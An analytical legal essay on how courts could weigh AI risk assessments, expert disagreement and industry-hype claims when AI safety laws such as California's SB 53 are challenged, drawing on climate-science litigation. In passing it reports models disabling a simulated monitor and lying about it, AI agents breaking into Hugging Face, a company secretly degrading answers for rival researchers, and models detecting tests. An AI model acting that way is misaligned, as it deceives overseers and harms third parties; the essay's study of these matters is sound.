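The International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. According to the report, this would require an AI that has the necessary abilities, tends to use them against people's wishes and operates somewhere it can do damage. The report found early signs of the abilities. When researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs," some disabled a simulated monitoring system and then gave false accounts of what they had done. But AI systems lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers for copies of themselves. The report concluded that current systems could not cause a loss of control.

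"Current" there means before December 2025, the report's cutoff for new research. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so a developer who quoted the chapter on cyberattacks without its date would mislead the court. The state shouldn't overstate the attack either. It probably doesn't meet the definition of loss of control, because OpenAI moved to contain its agents once it discovered what they had done.

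For progress up to 2030, the writers use four scenarios from the OECD and treat all of them as plausible.

- Progress stalls. AI does quickly what takes a person hours, but still makes things up and needs a lot of supervision.
- Progress slows. AI becomes a useful assistant that can use a computer and handle somewhat longer jobs.
- Progress continues. AI completes many professional tasks that would take a person a month.
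- Progress accelerates. AI matches or exceeds people at mental work and pursues broad goals without supervision.

None of the four scenarios comes with a probability. A legislature that cited only the last, or a developer who cited only the first, would be choosing an extreme end of the range.

The AI reports generally handle disagreement by explaining what each side believes and why. On loss of control, they note that some experts find even human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the problem in time. They attribute the dispute to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will use it. Each topic ends with a list of missing evidence. A judge can learn from the reports what the experts disagree about, but not how many hold each view, which only surveys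 of researchers have tried to measure.

### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created a second body in 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 experts come from every region, serve in a personal capacity and have no regulatory role, according to UNRIC's *AI explained*. The panel published its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026) on July 1, 2026. In announcing it, the United Nations (2026) warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The first comprehensive report should follow in 2027. Governments will discuss it in New York that May, according to Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded.

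Bengio also co-chairs this panel. The two bodies have different members, but a legislature that cited their reports as independent confirmation of each other would invite questions about their shared leadership.

### How the IPCC works

The model for both bodies is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN's environment and weather agencies set up in 1988. It has 195 member governments and does no research of its own. Governments and observer organizations nominate scientists, and an elected group of senior scientists picks the authors. For the 2021 volume on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors assessed more than 14,000 publications and answered about 78,000 review comments.

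Each volume has long technical chapters and a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates must reach consensus on every sentence of the summary. The authors attend and can refuse a change that contradicts their chapters. Governments then accept the chapters without editing them sentence by sentence.

This procedure gives governments a chance to remove facts they dislike. In 2014, some of them used it to remove from a summary several figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. But the procedure also makes the remaining sentences very useful in a lawsuit, because a government will struggle to dispute a sentence its own delegates approved.

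IPCC authors attach fixed meanings to words about probability.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | Above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC rates its confidence in a finding separately, on a five-step scale from very low to very high. The rating depends on how good the evidence is and how much experts agree about it. In the 2007 assessment these ratings also had numbers, with "high confidence" meaning about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, but the IPCC has since dropped the numbers.

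The fixed terms let outsiders follow a claim over time. In 2001 the IPCC considered it likely that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. It changed this to very likely in 2007, and in 2013 it called human influence extremely likely to be the main cause. In 2021 it called human influence on the climate "unequivocal." The AI report also uses words such as "very likely" in places, but without a scale like the IPCC's.

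### What courts did with the climate reports

In 2003 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) refused to limit greenhouse gases from new cars, partly because it considered the science too unsettled. Massachusetts and other states sued. When the case, *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), reached the Supreme Court, the agency did not dispute that human emissions contribute to warming. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for five justices, mentioned the IPCC's early reports as background but relied more on a 2001 report by the National Research Council. That report and sworn statements that the EPA had not challenged helped show that rising seas were harming Massachusetts, which gave the state the right to sue.

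The same report also conceded that a causal link between greenhouse gases and twentieth-century warming "cannot be unequivocally established." The EPA had quoted that line when it refused to regulate, and Justice Antonin Scalia quoted it again in dissent. The majority was not persuaded because the Clean Air Act requires only a judgment that pollution "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health or welfare. *Eliminating the Foundation* (Kranz, Jenks and Dewey, 2026) explains that the Court left the agency with the scientific question of whether it had enough information to make that judgment. The agency could not avoid answering just because some uncertainty remained.

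In its 2009 endangerment finding, the EPA concluded that six greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, relying heavily on assessments by the IPCC and American scientific bodies. Industry groups and several states contested the science and argued that the agency had handed its judgment to outsiders. In *Coalition for Responsible Regulation v. EPA* (2012), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., replied that the EPA was "not required to re-prove the existence of the atom" whenever it faced a scientific question. The challengers also found mistakes in an IPCC report, including the wrong figure for how much of the Netherlands lies below sea level, but the court did not think these undermined the EPA's conclusion. The same court rejected another challenge in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear either case, according to Skadden's *The Future of Climate Change Regulation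 and Litigation After EPA's Repeal* (2026).

The 2012 decision is the best American precedent for a government that relies on somebody else's assessment. But the court was reviewing an agency's decision under a deferential standard, as the Supreme Court did in *Baltimore Gas*, a case about nuclear waste. The 2012 case also did not involve a free speech right.

Dutch courts based an emissions target on an IPCC report. The environmental group Urgenda sued the Dutch government for doing too little about emissions. Both sides accepted the climate science. The IPCC had reported in 2007 that developed countries would need to cut emissions by 25 to 40 percent from 1990 levels by 2020 to have a reasonable chance of keeping warming below 2 degrees. The government argued that this range, which covered developed countries as a group, did not bind the Netherlands individually. In *Urgenda* (2019), the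 Dutch Supreme Court disagreed and upheld an order to cut emissions by at least 25 percent. It used the range, and governments' repeated endorsement of it at climate conferences, to decide what the rights to life and to private and family life required.

Sixteen young people challenged a Montana law that stopped state agencies from considering greenhouse gases when they reviewed projects such as coal mines. At the 2023 trial in *Held v. Montana*, climate scientists, including a former IPCC author, explained the research, including the IPCC's findings, and how warming was harming the plaintiffs. The state could cross-examine these witnesses. It had planned to call the climatologist Judith Curry but decided not to, so the judge heard no climate scientist contradict the plaintiffs' experts. The state argued mainly that its own emissions were too small to matter. The judge ruled that the law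 violated the state constitution's right to a clean and healthful environment, and the Montana Supreme Court agreed in 2024.

In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of older women argued that Switzerland was failing to protect them from heat waves. The European Court of Human Rights relied on IPCC reports to find that climate change threatens human rights and that governments can still limit it. It noted that neither Switzerland nor the other governments taking part in the case had questioned those findings. The court held that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life, partly because the country had not set a national limit on its remaining emissions.

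The science was equally uncontested when the International Court of Justice gave its advisory opinion in July 2025. The participating countries agreed that the IPCC's reports are the best available science on the causes and consequences of climate change. The judges used the reports to describe the danger and to help explain how much care international law requires of each country. The opinion is not binding, but other courts can cite it.

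In four of these cases, the parties accepted the basic science or offered no expert to dispute it, so judges had little reason to test the reports. The judges mostly used the reports against governments that had done too little, whereas an American state would use an AI report to defend a law that burdens speech. Agreement about the climate did not save California's SB 261 in that kind of case.

### The dissenting report and the repeal

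In 2025 the American government commissioned its own scientific dissent. Energy Secretary Chris Wright picked five scientists, including Curry, for a Climate Working Group. He did so shortly after the White House had dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the next national climate assessment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). The group's July 2025 report argued that climate models exaggerate warming. The EPA cited the report when it proposed to repeal the endangerment finding, arguing in part that the science was too uncertain.

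More than 85 scientists published a long rebuttal. In September 2025 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases was beyond scientific dispute.

The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued over how Wright had set up the group. A 1972 law, the Federal Advisory Committee Act, generally requires outside groups that advise federal agencies to meet in public, open their records and have a fair balance of views. The Energy Department claimed an exception for groups that merely exchange information with officials, but Judge William Young rejected this in September 2025. He found that no reasonable jury could have seen the group's report as a mere literature review, according to the Climate Litigation Database's summary of the ruling in *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. The government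 later stopped contesting the violation, according to E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*. Young entered judgment in January 2026 without deciding whether the five scientists were right.

The EPA dropped the argument that the science was too uncertain before it published the repeal on February 18, 2026. According to Kranz and colleagues, the agency now reads the Clean Air Act as covering only pollution with local or regional effects. It also argues that new American vehicles emit too little to matter, that limiting their emissions is costly and futile, and that Congress never clearly gave it this power. Kranz and colleagues object that "too little to matter" is itself a scientific conclusion, and that the Supreme Court called these emissions a "meaningful contribution" in 2007. The agency also repeated some of its earlier doubt as a legal argument, describing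 the path from emissions to harm as "too uncertain, conjectural, remote, and convoluted."

Seventeen health and environmental organizations sued the same day, and 24 states and a group of cities and counties followed in March, according to Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program reports that challengers also asked the EPA to reconsider because the agency had relied on technical analyses it carried out after public comment closed. In June some groups brought a separate suit over the agency's procedures (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process*). In mid-August the appeals court had still not set a schedule for the main arguments, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog that opposes climate regulation.

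No court in these suits had yet decided whether a minority report could justify the repeal, and because the EPA changed its argument, none may have to. The agency may have expected to lose on the science, but it also had another reason to prefer the legal argument. If judges agree that the Clean Air Act doesn't cover greenhouse gases, no later administration can use the act to regulate them, whereas a later administration could easily reverse a finding of scientific uncertainty.

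The Federal Advisory Committee Act does not bind California, but a developer could make a similar complaint about a state panel. Newsom chose the experts whose report is cited in SB 53's findings, so the state should be able to explain how he chose them and who reviewed their drafts. The federal government could also commission a skeptical report on AI. Five climate skeptics had to answer decades of assessments that contradicted them, whereas AI skeptics could begin by quoting the 2026 edition, which already describes views like theirs as part of expert opinion.

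### Where the climate comparison breaks down

| | Climate change | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Measured trends | Carbon dioxide, temperature and sea level, over many decades | Test scores and the length of tasks AI can complete, over a few years |
| Tested models | Old temperature projections, which scientists have checked against later measurements | None that predict catastrophes |
| Agreement | Nearly all climate scientists accept that people are causing the warming | Estimates run from almost zero to above 90 percent |
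| Approval | Governments approve the summary line by line | The writers decide, after outside review |
| Terms for uncertainty | Fixed, with numerical ranges | Ordinary words |

AI risk lacks the tested forecasting models that climate science has, and this matters most under *Turner*. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 temperature projections published between 1970 and 2007 with what later happened. Ten matched the measurements, and 14 did after the researchers accounted for actual emissions. A judge asked to trust a climate forecast can look at that record. AI researchers have measured a trend in the length of tasks that models can complete, and they can check next year whether it continued. But the trend measures ability, and nobody has tested a method for estimating deaths from ability.

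The lack of government approval partly helps the state, because no diplomat could weaken the AI report's wording, which makes the report harder to dismiss as politics. But the state loses the advantage that Urgenda had, since no government has committed itself to the text. OpenAI and Meta haven't either, because reviewing a draft doesn't mean agreeing with it.

Climate scientists agree on the cause of warming but still disagree about how fast ice sheets will collapse and how much damage each degree will do, so a developer would be wrong to treat their field as free of serious disagreement. IPCC authors give their findings on those questions lower confidence ratings without weakening their findings on the cause. A court could separate the findings in the AI report in the same way, because expert disagreement about extinction doesn't cast doubt on the finding that criminals use AI in cyberattacks.

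### What an assessment that admits disagreement can support

The AI report is good evidence of what researchers had observed by the end of 2025. A state could cite it to show that models had helped with laboratory problems and that attackers had used them to automate most of an intrusion. An expert witness could explain the underlying studies in court, as the scientists did in *Held*. On forecasts, the report supports only the claim that people who have studied the evidence consider a loss of control possible and have given reasons.

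Under *Turner*, admitting the disagreement probably helps the state, which may choose a side even if its source acknowledges the other view. The admission also avoids a false claim of consensus like the one that embarrassed Congress in *Gonzales*. The state would still need evidence for the side it chose, and the studies cited in its source are more useful for this than the source's description of the debate.

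The same passages would help the developer under strict scrutiny, or in a dispute over a required warning. If a state made companies warn users about loss of control, the developer could cite the state's own best source to show that some experts consider such scenarios implausible.

*Massachusetts v. EPA* doesn't help the state here. The admission in the National Research Council's report mattered little in that case because, under the law Congress had written, the EPA had to judge only what it could reasonably anticipate. SB 53 has similar language, covering "foreseeable and material" risks, but California wrote that definition itself. A legislature can set a low standard of proof for its own agencies, but not for a court deciding whether the law violates the First Amendment.

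California passed SB 53 in September 2025, so only the first edition could have been in its legislative record. The state could still offer the second edition as later confirmation, much as the government used newer evidence in *Turner*. The final New York and Illinois laws came after the second edition, so their legislatures could have considered it before acting.

The 2026 edition gives a state less help in showing that its law would work. It recommends no policy, and it warns that acting too early can lock in measures that don't work. A developer would certainly quote that warning. But the report also observes that developers have reasons to withhold important information, which supports a law that requires disclosure. It found that safety testing before release had become less reliable because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. This is a problem for California,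 because a published risk assessment is less useful if the tests behind it can miss a dangerous ability.

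## Testing the claim that catastrophe warnings are industry hype

A developer that can't refute the evidence of danger can still attack the credibility of the people who supplied it. Many of the best-known warnings about AI come from companies that sell it, and critics say those companies gain by frightening people. A judge who believed this might discount much of the state's record. But the critics make at least four different charges, and evidence against one may support another.

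### What the critics allege

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, thinks the warnings work as advertising. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, she says that "doomerism is another kind of AI hype," because a system that could kill everyone must be very powerful. Sam Altman of OpenAI similarly compared its competitor Anthropic to a company that threatens to drop a bomb on people and offers to sell them a shelter, calling this "incredible marketing," according to Ng's *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (2026).

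A second charge is regulatory capture, which *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes as an industry coming to dominate the agencies or legislatures that oversee it. Ng told the Senate in 2023 that large companies exaggerate the danger to get rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" for the same purpose. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering."

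Others complain that the warnings divert attention. In the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote that company research reports "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios" and away from harms such as wrongful arrests, wage theft and deepfake pornography.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and then hear the same belief from their colleagues. They write that among people who work on AI safety, a high estimate of doom has become a way to "signal one’s identity and commitment to the cause." They don't allege bad faith. LeCun has sometimes sounded closer to this view. In 2026 he dismissed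 the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model as "BS from self-delusion," according to Telecom Live's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*, which implies that the people raising the alarm believed it. Ng also accepts that some worried people are sincere, although he thinks nonprofits invent "phantoms" to raise money and individuals earn speaking fees.

A developer's brief would therefore misrepresent some of these people if it cited them all as saying the danger is a corporate trick.

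### Warnings from people with nothing to sell

If the warnings were only advertising or lobbying, they should come mainly from people who profit from AI. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, when there was no AI industry to promote. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are professors. Geoffrey Hinton answered Ng's charge in 2023 by pointing out that he had left Google so that he could speak freely. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticize the company, although he expected this to cost him about $1.7 million in shares, most of what he owned. (OpenAI later dropped the demand.)

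None of this shows that they are right, and some of them have smaller interests that a state should disclose. Hinton was an early investor in Cohere, another AI company. In 2025, Bengio founded a nonprofit that depends on donors, several of whom worry about AI, so Ng's point about fundraising applies to it.

Company leaders' motives are harder to judge. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote privately to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It suggests that Altman feared AI before he had an AI product to sell, but he was writing to a rich man who already feared AI and whose support he wanted.

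Critics can also cite GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI withheld the full version in February 2019 because people might misuse it, and the decision got worldwide publicity. OpenAI released the full version nine months later, having found no strong evidence of misuse.

The advertising theory has trouble explaining why Meta and Nvidia, which also profit from AI, have mostly played down the danger. It also has trouble explaining what happened to Anthropic in June 2026, when the U.S. government restricted exports of Mythos and of Fable, a version with more safeguards, and Anthropic had to switch Fable off for all users worldwide. Ng thinks the company's fear-based marketing backfired. He may be right, but two months later Anthropic's Dario Amodei was still defending the company's talk of risk.

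A warning can serve as advertising and still be true. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, regardless of what OpenAI hoped to gain from earlier warnings about what AI could do.

### What the companies asked lawmakers for

The capture theory predicts that companies will support rules their rivals can't afford to follow. In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate for a federal agency to license the most capable models, and licensing is the kind of rule Ng feared. The companies' positions on actual bills have been less consistent. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports, for example, that the two companies endorsed different versions of the same safety bill in Massachusetts.

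| Bill | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Opposed it | Sought changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Asked the governor to accept compliance with federal or European commitments instead | Endorsed it |
| New York RAISE Act, December 2025 | Expressed support when the governor first signed it | Same |
| Massachusetts frontier safety bill, 2026 | Endorsed a version without the testing and penalties in the next column | Endorsed independent tests every six months, public reports and civil penalties |

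OpenAI warned of disaster in public but resisted SB 1047, the strictest bill that addressed it. *Time* reported in 2023 that the company had also lobbied European officials to weaken their AI law while its chief executive was calling for regulation. This record fits poorly with the claim that the warnings are meant to bring about strict rules that keep out rivals, because a company with that aim should have welcomed SB 1047. It is more consistent with the claim that the warnings are advertising.

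Anthropic's record is consistent with both regulatory capture and sincerity. It had published its own safety framework in 2023, so a law requiring one would require little change from it, and its endorsement of SB 53 is weak evidence of its motives. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that Amodei says the company tries "very hard" to back proposals that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. SB 53 supports his claim, because its heaviest duties fall only on the largest developers. Sacks objects that models would wait in "long queues" for approval, which is a reasonable worry about licensing, but SB 53 doesn't require approval.

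The critics have a better case on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. As Axios reports, OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and both would gain if the government restricted them. Amodei's stated reason is that a developer can't revoke access or update the safeguards after release, which is true but also helps a company that sells access to closed models. Ng adds that Anthropic restricted the use of Fable for building competing models. At first the company secretly gave worse answers to people doing that research, and it disclosed the practice only after a backlash. A judge should therefore discount a company's warning about its rivals' models more than a warning about its own.

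Proof of regulatory capture could matter even under rational-basis review. In *Merrifield v. Lockyer* (2008), a case about pest-control licenses, the Ninth Circuit said that protecting some businesses from others is not, by itself, a legitimate reason for a law. But a developer challenging SB 53 would have to show that the law had no plausible safety purpose, and a lobbyist's motive would not prove that.

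AI companies' support for a slowdown is also ambiguous evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, but while a coordinated slowdown would hurt them in some ways, it would also stop rivals from catching up. OpenAI's two-week pause of some of its training that summer is better evidence of real concern, because its competitors could keep working. But the pause came after the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI also had its reputation to protect.

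### Diversion and honest error

In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the charge that catastrophe warnings divert attention from present harms, using experiments on more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about AI wiping out humanity became more worried about that, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments can't show how legislators divide their time, but California passed both SB 53 and a law on companion chatbots in the same session. Courts also generally let a legislature address one problem before another, so the diversion charge is a stronger argument in a committee than in a lawsuit.

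Evidence about motives can't rebut Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because it applies even if every forecaster is honest. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other reports 1 percent whenever the true probability is lower, so he badly overstates the chance of very rare events. They calculate that, under one common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to tell with confidence which forecaster was better. A community that exaggerated the probability of rare disasters therefore could not, in practice, discover this from its track record. The same rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to give a higher estimate.

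This is a serious objection to using anyone's percentage, but it isn't evidence that the danger is small. *AI as Normal Technology* leaves out the reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk because it holds that those who want to restrict freedom must justify their numbers. Strict scrutiny also puts the burden of proof on the state, but rational-basis review puts it on whoever challenges the law. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and a state could argue that incident reports and whistleblower protection qualify. Their later essay on the costs of "extraordinary" intervention, introduced in the Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), would be more useful against a law that kept a model off the market.

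### The skeptics' own interests

The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* points out that LeCun first made the accusation of regulatory capture while working for Meta, which relied on open models. Meta opposed SB 1047 and launched a California political action committee with Google in early 2026, according to Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*. LeCun has since left to start a company developing a different kind of AI from today's chatbots, and he still thinks fears of catastrophe are silly. Hinton, who left Google, still thinks they are justified. Both men kept their opinions after leaving their employers, so salary probably doesn't explain either view.

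When Sacks attacked Anthropic while serving in government, Gizmodo noted that he had made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies. Ng runs a fund that invests in AI startups, which strict rules could hurt. He also sits on the board of Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, so he has financial interests on both sides of the dispute.

Academic papers need the same check, because *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) finds that the norms for disclosing company funding are lenient. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examines an article that urged lawmakers to base AI policy on evidence, and reports that five of its seventeen authors had company affiliations the article didn't disclose. The five included a vice president at Meta and Fei-Fei Li, a founder of the startup World Labs. Li opposed SB 1047 and later co-led the expert group whose report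 SB 53 cites. Her background makes it hard for a developer to dismiss that report as the work of alarmists, but the state should disclose her tie to World Labs before a developer raises it.

Tobacco companies played down the dangers of their product rather than exaggerating them. After studies linked smoking to cancer, they announced in more than 400 newspapers in 1954 that they would pay for research into the question. One company wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product." In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on whether secondhand smoke is harmful. Of the 31 by authors with ties to the industry, 29 concluded that it was not, compared with 10 of the other 75. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the companies had deceived the public for decades, and an appeals court upheld most of her ruling.

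*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) compares AI companies that dismiss the danger to tobacco companies. The comparison is a good reason to ask who pays a skeptic, but it doesn't show that the skeptics are wrong, because the tobacco companies were denying strong evidence about people who had already fallen ill. Nobody has comparable evidence about an AI catastrophe.

Internal documents were crucial to Kessler's findings, so both sides in an AI case should ask for them. An email in which executives laughed at a danger they had described to legislators would be strong evidence that the company's warnings were hype. If a company had told the court that the danger was imaginary, a private test result showing serious danger would be strong evidence for the state.

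### How courts treat an interested expert

American courts rarely exclude testimony because the witness has something to gain. In *United States v. Abel* (1984), the Supreme Court explained that proof of bias is almost always relevant because jurors need it to judge a witness's credibility. When *Daubert* returned to the Ninth Circuit in 1995, the court gave more credit to experts whose opinions came from research done independently of the lawsuit. Legislatures are at least as free to consider testimony from interested witnesses, as the industry testimony in *Turner* showed.

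Courts are more willing to trust statements that hurt the speaker. A federal hearsay rule admits certain statements by an unavailable witness if they were so damaging to the witness's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made them only if they were true. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), a case about a confession, the Supreme Court held that the rule covers only the damaging parts of a statement and not the self-serving remarks around them. The same distinction is useful for weighing what AI companies say. A developer's warning that its model could help someone make a weapon is more credible because it invites lawsuits and regulation. That added credibility doesn't extend to a self-serving claim made alongside it, such as that only careful companies should be allowed to build such models.

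The Supreme Court was much harsher about funding in *Exxon Shipping v. Baker* (2008), in which Exxon challenged $2.5 billion in punitive damages for the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Mock-jury experiments by Cass Sunstein and other researchers suggested that such awards were unpredictable, which helped Exxon's case. Justice David Souter didn't find any mistake in the research, but he wrote in a footnote that because Exxon had paid for part of it, "we decline to rely on it." He used studies of real verdicts instead and cut the award to about $508 million.

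Souter's footnote did not create a rule, and it would be a bad one for AI, because the people who know most about the newest models work for the companies that build them. Industry money is also hard to avoid in universities. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), a paper that compares Big Tech's influence on academics with Big Tobacco's, discloses that one of its authors gets funding from an institute that receives about a third of its money from industry. But a judge can use Souter's method to test how much a record depends on people with a stake in the outcome.

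### Taking the interested sources out

1. For each item in the record, on both sides, write down who paid for it and what they would gain if a court believed it.
2. Set aside everything from companies, their investors and trade groups, and from advocacy groups that sponsored the bill or raise money by warning about AI.
3. Put back any admission that hurt the speaker, but only the part that hurt.
4. Ask whether a reasonable legislator could still conclude that the danger is real and that the law would reduce it.

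A typical record on a frontier AI law would come out roughly like this.

| Item | Interest | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings from AI company chiefs | They sell AI | Out |
| Anthropic's report of a largely automated cyberattack | It sells AI and endorsed SB 53 | The admission that attackers misused its model stays |
| Test in which a model beat 94 percent of virology experts | The Center for AI Safety helped write it, and its affiliate co-sponsored SB 1047 | Out |
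| AI Impacts surveys | Some funding from people worried about AI | Out |
| OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack | Admission | Stays |
| Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute | Government body, though it needs the companies' cooperation | Stays |
| University researchers without company ties, worried or skeptical | None obvious | Their reasons stay |
| Skeptical testimony from company scientists, investors and trade groups | Regulation could cost them money | Out |

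The state still has a fairly good case on cyberattacks. In 2025 the British institute reported that models completed about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024, and the Hugging Face attack happened outside any test. Together these would probably meet the *Turner* requirement of substantial evidence that the danger is real. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* describes LeCun's objection to the report of the automated attack. That objection would no longer matter much, because the state wouldn't need Anthropic's claim that the attack ran almost without human oversight.

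Excluding tests that developers or worried nonprofits ran or paid for would leave much less evidence on biological weapons, since they make up many of the relevant tests. The state could ask a government laboratory or a university to repeat them. The developer would lose its best-known witnesses but keep Narayanan and Kapoor, whose objection to the percentages would be just as strong.

The claim that the law would work loses the most support under this test. Step 2 excludes almost all the evidence on whether publishing a safety framework makes developers more careful, because most of it comes from the developers themselves. Some independent evidence shows that voluntary disclosure is unreliable. University researchers who grade AI companies on transparency gave them an average of 58 out of 100 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025, although the criteria changed in between. That helps explain why a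 state would make disclosure compulsory, but a legislature would still need an independent study of whether disclosure changes what the companies do.

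## Judging a whole record: a worked example

A judge considers all the evidence together and has to decide how much weight to give a survey when the same record includes a forecasting tournament that contradicts it. News coverage has not shown a court doing this for a frontier safety law, so the state, law, lawsuit and one witness in this example are invented. The other items in the record are real documents.

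### The invented law

In early 2027 an imaginary state passes the Model Release Testing Act, which covers AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer may not release such a model, as a paid service or a free download, until a state-approved outside tester has checked it for catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as California's SB 53 does. The tester has 90 days. If the tester finds an unreasonable risk, the developer must fix the model and resubmit it until it passes. A developer sues to block the whole law before it takes effect.

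The Act is closer to SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed, than to SB 53. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, SB 1047 covered models that used the same amount of computing and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have needed reasonable safeguards and a risk assessment, subject to outside auditing, before using or releasing the models.

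| Item in the record | Content |
|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Median of 10 percent for human extinction or similar disempowerment, with no date |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent for extinction by 2100 |
| Signed statement, 2023 | Extinction risk should be a global priority; no probability |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Tests and incidents involving cyberattacks and biology; both sides of the dispute over loss of control |
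| Testimony of Dr. Ortiz, an invented computer scientist | Nobody can check these forecasts, search engines already offer most of the dangerous information, and delays would hold up useful tools |

The survey's median is about 26 times the tournament's, though the survey also counted disempowerment and set no deadline. Neither covered the smaller incidents that the Act is meant to prevent.

### If the Act regulates conduct

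If the judge sees a model as a product and compares the Act to a rule that an elevator must pass inspection before anyone rides in it, rational-basis review applies and the state wins easily.

*Minnesota v. Clover Leaf Creamery* (1981) shows how little the developer's evidence would matter. Minnesota had banned milk in throwaway plastic containers but allowed paperboard cartons, partly to save energy and reduce waste. The state's courts heard evidence and concluded that the ban would not achieve those goals. The Supreme Court upheld the ban because its effectiveness was at least debatable.

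In the AI case, the disagreement among experts itself proves that the question is debatable. Any one of the sources warning of risk would be enough, even the signed statement. The result would be the same even if Dr. Ortiz were the most convincing witness at the hearing.

### If the Act is a content-neutral burden on speech

Suppose the judge thinks that releasing a model is speech, but that the Act is content-neutral because computing power alone determines which models it covers. Under *Turner*, the gap between the survey and the tournament isn't enough to strike down the Act, but the survey offers little support for upholding it. The international assessment carries the most weight, because a judge can follow its citations to studies of what models have done.

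The state doesn't need to run its own experiments. In *Erie v. Pap's A.M.* (2000), a case about nude dancing, Justice Souter summarized the earlier rule that a city may rely on other cities' evidence if it reasonably believes the evidence is relevant. But he also wrote that intermediate scrutiny requires the government to show some evidence of the harm.

Two appeals court decisions suggest how much evidence is enough. New Hampshire banned voters from sharing photographs of their marked ballots, arguing that new technology could make vote buying easier. The state had no recent examples of vote buying, and the law failed intermediate scrutiny in *Rideout v. Gardner* (2016). Philadelphia barred employers from asking job applicants about their past pay, to narrow pay gaps. A trial judge thought the city's evidence was too thin, but the Third Circuit found it sufficient in *Greater Phila Chamber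 Commerce v. City of Philadelphia* (2020). The imaginary state's evidence on cyberattacks is at least as good as Philadelphia's, since AI agents have already broken into a real company. Its evidence on loss of control is closer to New Hampshire's.

The outcome would also depend on the judge. Lee finds in *Manipulating Legislative Facts* that the Supreme Court evaluates legislatures' factual claims inconsistently even when it applies intermediate scrutiny, depending on factors such as the medium and the perceived importance of the speech. Valeska (2026) describes the test as cycling between rigor and deference.

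The state would find it harder to justify the remedy than to prove the danger. Models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, so the state would have to show that outside testing still catches enough problems to justify a 90-day wait. It would also have to show that it seriously considered milder measures, such as letting developers release a model while the tester works.

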